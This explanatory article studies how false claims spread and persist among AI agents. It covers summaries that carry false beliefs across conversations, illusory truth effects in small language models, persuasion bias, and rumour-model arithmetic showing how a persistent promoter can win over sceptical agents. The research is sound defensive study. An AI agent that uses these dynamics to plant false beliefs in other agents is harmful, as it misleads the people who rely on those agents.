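A reset clears an agent's context, which removes a false claim that exists nowhere else, but also removes the correction and any record of who proved unreliable. Stored notes, shared documents and web pages remain, so the agent may soon find the claim again. In experiments by Yu and colleagues, private notes alone did little to spread a claim, but beliefs persisted after the promoter stopped promoting it.

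### False memories that survive a summary

Xu, An and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents "Misremember" Collectively*, tested whether a false belief survives when a summary replaces the conversation that produced it. They asked 13 models 4,838 multiple-choice questions, first alone and then after a group of agents had argued for the same wrong answer. In the short-term test, the model answered within that conversation. In the long-term test, it answered in a new conversation containing only a summary of the old one.

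The table shows the share of initially correct answers that became wrong, using groups whose members had no special roles.

| Model | Same conversation | Summary only |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 27.4% | 3.0% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 15.5% | 11.3% |
| GPT-4o | 46.0% | 36.5% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 53.3% | 21.5% |
| Qwen3-235B | 67.0% | 47.7% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 53.3% | 49.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 61.7% | 85.1% |

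Xu and colleagues attribute the general fall to "memory decay", but this differs from human forgetting because the text does not fade with time. The summary removed the other agents' messages and kept some of their conclusions. A summary leaves room for doubt only if it attributes a claim to the group instead of stating it as fact. Such differences in wording could explain why GPT-5 recovered almost completely and Llama 3.1 8B got worse. The experiment had no human participants, so it does not show whether people would have kept more or fewer of the false beliefs.

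When GPT-4o was prompted to settle on its own answer before considering the group's, the short-term error rate in the table fell from 46.0% to 17.8%. But training models to resist false claims can also make them reject correct answers. After Xu and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B only on examples of resisting false claims, it abandoned 38.5% of its initially correct answers when the other agents also gave the right answer. Adding examples of accepting good advice reduced that share to 1.1%.

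### Resets in the rumour model

Resets change Daley and Kendall's forecast because they turn informed agents back into ignorants. Suppose that every agent loses its memory at a rate ρ, and that the rates of spreading and stifling are both 1. The equation for the spreaders becomes

I′ = I(2S − 1 − ρ)

As in the model of Nekovee and colleagues, forgetting creates a threshold, and a new claim dies out if ρ is 1 or more. If ρ is lower, the claim can circulate indefinitely in a large population, because resets keep supplying new ignorants. The share of ignorants settles at (1 + ρ)/2, so with ρ = 0.1, 45% of agents know the claim at any given time. Unlike in the classical model, every agent eventually hears it.

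Suppose some agents keep permanent notes and the rest do not. As long as the claim circulates, the note-keepers hear it, spread it for a while and become permanent stiflers. If note-keepers make up more than (1 − ρ)/2 of the population, or 45% in this example, the others cannot keep the claim going and it stops circulating, although the note-keepers may still believe it.

### Why people believe what they hear again

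In Daley and Kendall's model, repetition works against a rumour, because a spreader that meets an informed person stops spreading it. But repetition can make people more confident that a claim is true, which psychologists call the illusory truth effect. *Illusory Truth or Mere Exposure?* (Bouleimen, Pagan and Hannák, 2026) traces the finding to a 1977 experiment by Lynn Hasher and colleagues. Students rated the truth of 60 statements in three sessions two weeks apart, and gave higher ratings to those they had seen before, whether true or false. The usual explanation is that familiar statements are easier to process, and people mistake this ease for a sign of truth. Later experiments found the effect after a single exposure to fake news, and even for claims that contradicted what people knew.

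In 2003 the economists Peter DeMarzo, Dimitri Vayanos and Jeffrey Zwiebel described a related error they called persuasion bias, in which people treat repeated information as new because they do not work out how much of what they hear comes from a source they have already counted. This gives a psychological reason for the repeated averaging in DeGroot's model.

Suppose that B talks to A and C, who do not talk to each other. B is 90% sure that the Apollo-9 wristband exists, and A and C are each 10% sure. If all three are equally well informed, counting each opinion once gives an average of 37%. But if each agent keeps averaging its own belief equally with those it hears, B's opinion returns to it through A and C, and B counts it again. B ends up with three sevenths of the influence, and the group settles at 44%. DeMarzo and colleagues also showed that this process tends to align people's disagreements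 on many issues along a single scale, such as left to right.

Persuasion bias is an error about where information came from, while the illusory truth effect can occur even when a person knows that a statement is a repeat. An agent that receives the same article from three neighbours could show both.

### 336,000 ratings and four patterns

Bouleimen and colleagues tested for the illusory truth effect in four small models. Each model played a social media user and read five feeds of four posts each, which it could comment on, reshare or ignore. One statement appeared in every feed, and the other posts appeared once. In the same conversation, the model then rated the repeated statement and three new ones from 1 to 7. The study used 100 statements and ten sets of feeds, with several repetitions and settings, and produced 336,000 ratings.

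A higher truth rating for repeated statements doesn't by itself establish an illusory truth effect, because people also tend to like familiar things more (the mere exposure effect). So Bouleimen and colleagues also had models rate statements for importance, interest and sentiment, using a separate run for each quality. A model shows an illusory truth effect if repetition raises its truth ratings more than the others. If all the ratings rise alike, general liking can explain the result. The table gives the difference in ratings between repeated and new statements.

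| Model | Truth | Importance | Interest | Sentiment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | +0.98 | +0.61 | +0.08 | +0.70 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | +1.01 | +1.18 | +0.53 | +0.38 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | +0.10 | −0.15 | −0.11 | −0.32 |
| GPT-5-nano | −0.04 | 0.00 | −0.26 | −0.08 |

With repetition, Gemma's truth ratings rose most, so Bouleimen and colleagues attribute a genuine illusory truth effect to it. Qwen's importance ratings rose even more than its truth ratings, which suggests a general preference for repeated statements. Llama's truth ratings rose slightly, but its ratings became less favourable in other ways. Repetition had no significant effect on GPT-5-nano's truth ratings and lowered its ratings of how interesting the statements were, which the researchers interpret as mild scepticism.

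The distinction between Gemma and Qwen matters more for explaining their behaviour than for predicting how a false claim spreads. Both models' truth ratings rose by about one point when a statement was repeated. The increase was larger for statements that seemed doubtful at first. In one setting, the line fitted to Gemma's ratings implies that repetition raises a rating from 2 to 3.6, but adds only about 0.1 to a rating of 6.

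The study compared five exposures with none, so it cannot show whether five had more effect than one. The models could also comment on or reshare the repeated statement, and some may have rated it highly because that was consistent with their own earlier text. The surrounding posts accounted for about as much of the variation in ratings as the statements themselves did.

All four models are small, and larger ones may respond differently. Resistance to repetition may also be a poor predictor of resistance to discussion, in which agents encounter arguments as well as repeated claims. Bouleimen and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment by Geng and colleagues in which GPT-5's stated beliefs shifted by 54.7% after ten rounds of discussion.

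### One susceptible agent among others

A mixed group may contain a model that responds to repetition and one that does not. Suppose agent A, like Gemma, responds to it. In each round, A gives a weight of 0.6 to its own belief, 0.3 to B's and 0.1 to certainty that the claim is true, because it has just read the claim again. Agent B, like GPT-5-nano, ignores repetition and gives 0.6 to its own belief and 0.4 to A's. Both end up certain that the claim is true, whatever they believed at the start, because B keeps averaging in A's growing confidence.

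B needs its own evidence to resist the claim. If it gives A a weight of only 0.3 and the remaining 0.1 to a source in which the claim has a 10% probability, B's belief settles at 0.49 and A's at 0.61. A model unaffected by repetition therefore protects the group only if it also has a reason to doubt the claim.

Repetition can also persuade sceptics in the rumour model. An agent that accepts a claim with probability 0.1 normally decides only once. If each new hearing gives it another independent 10% chance of accepting, it has a 65% chance of accepting the claim within ten hearings. A persistent promoter could then persuade many of the sceptics who were supposed to protect the group.
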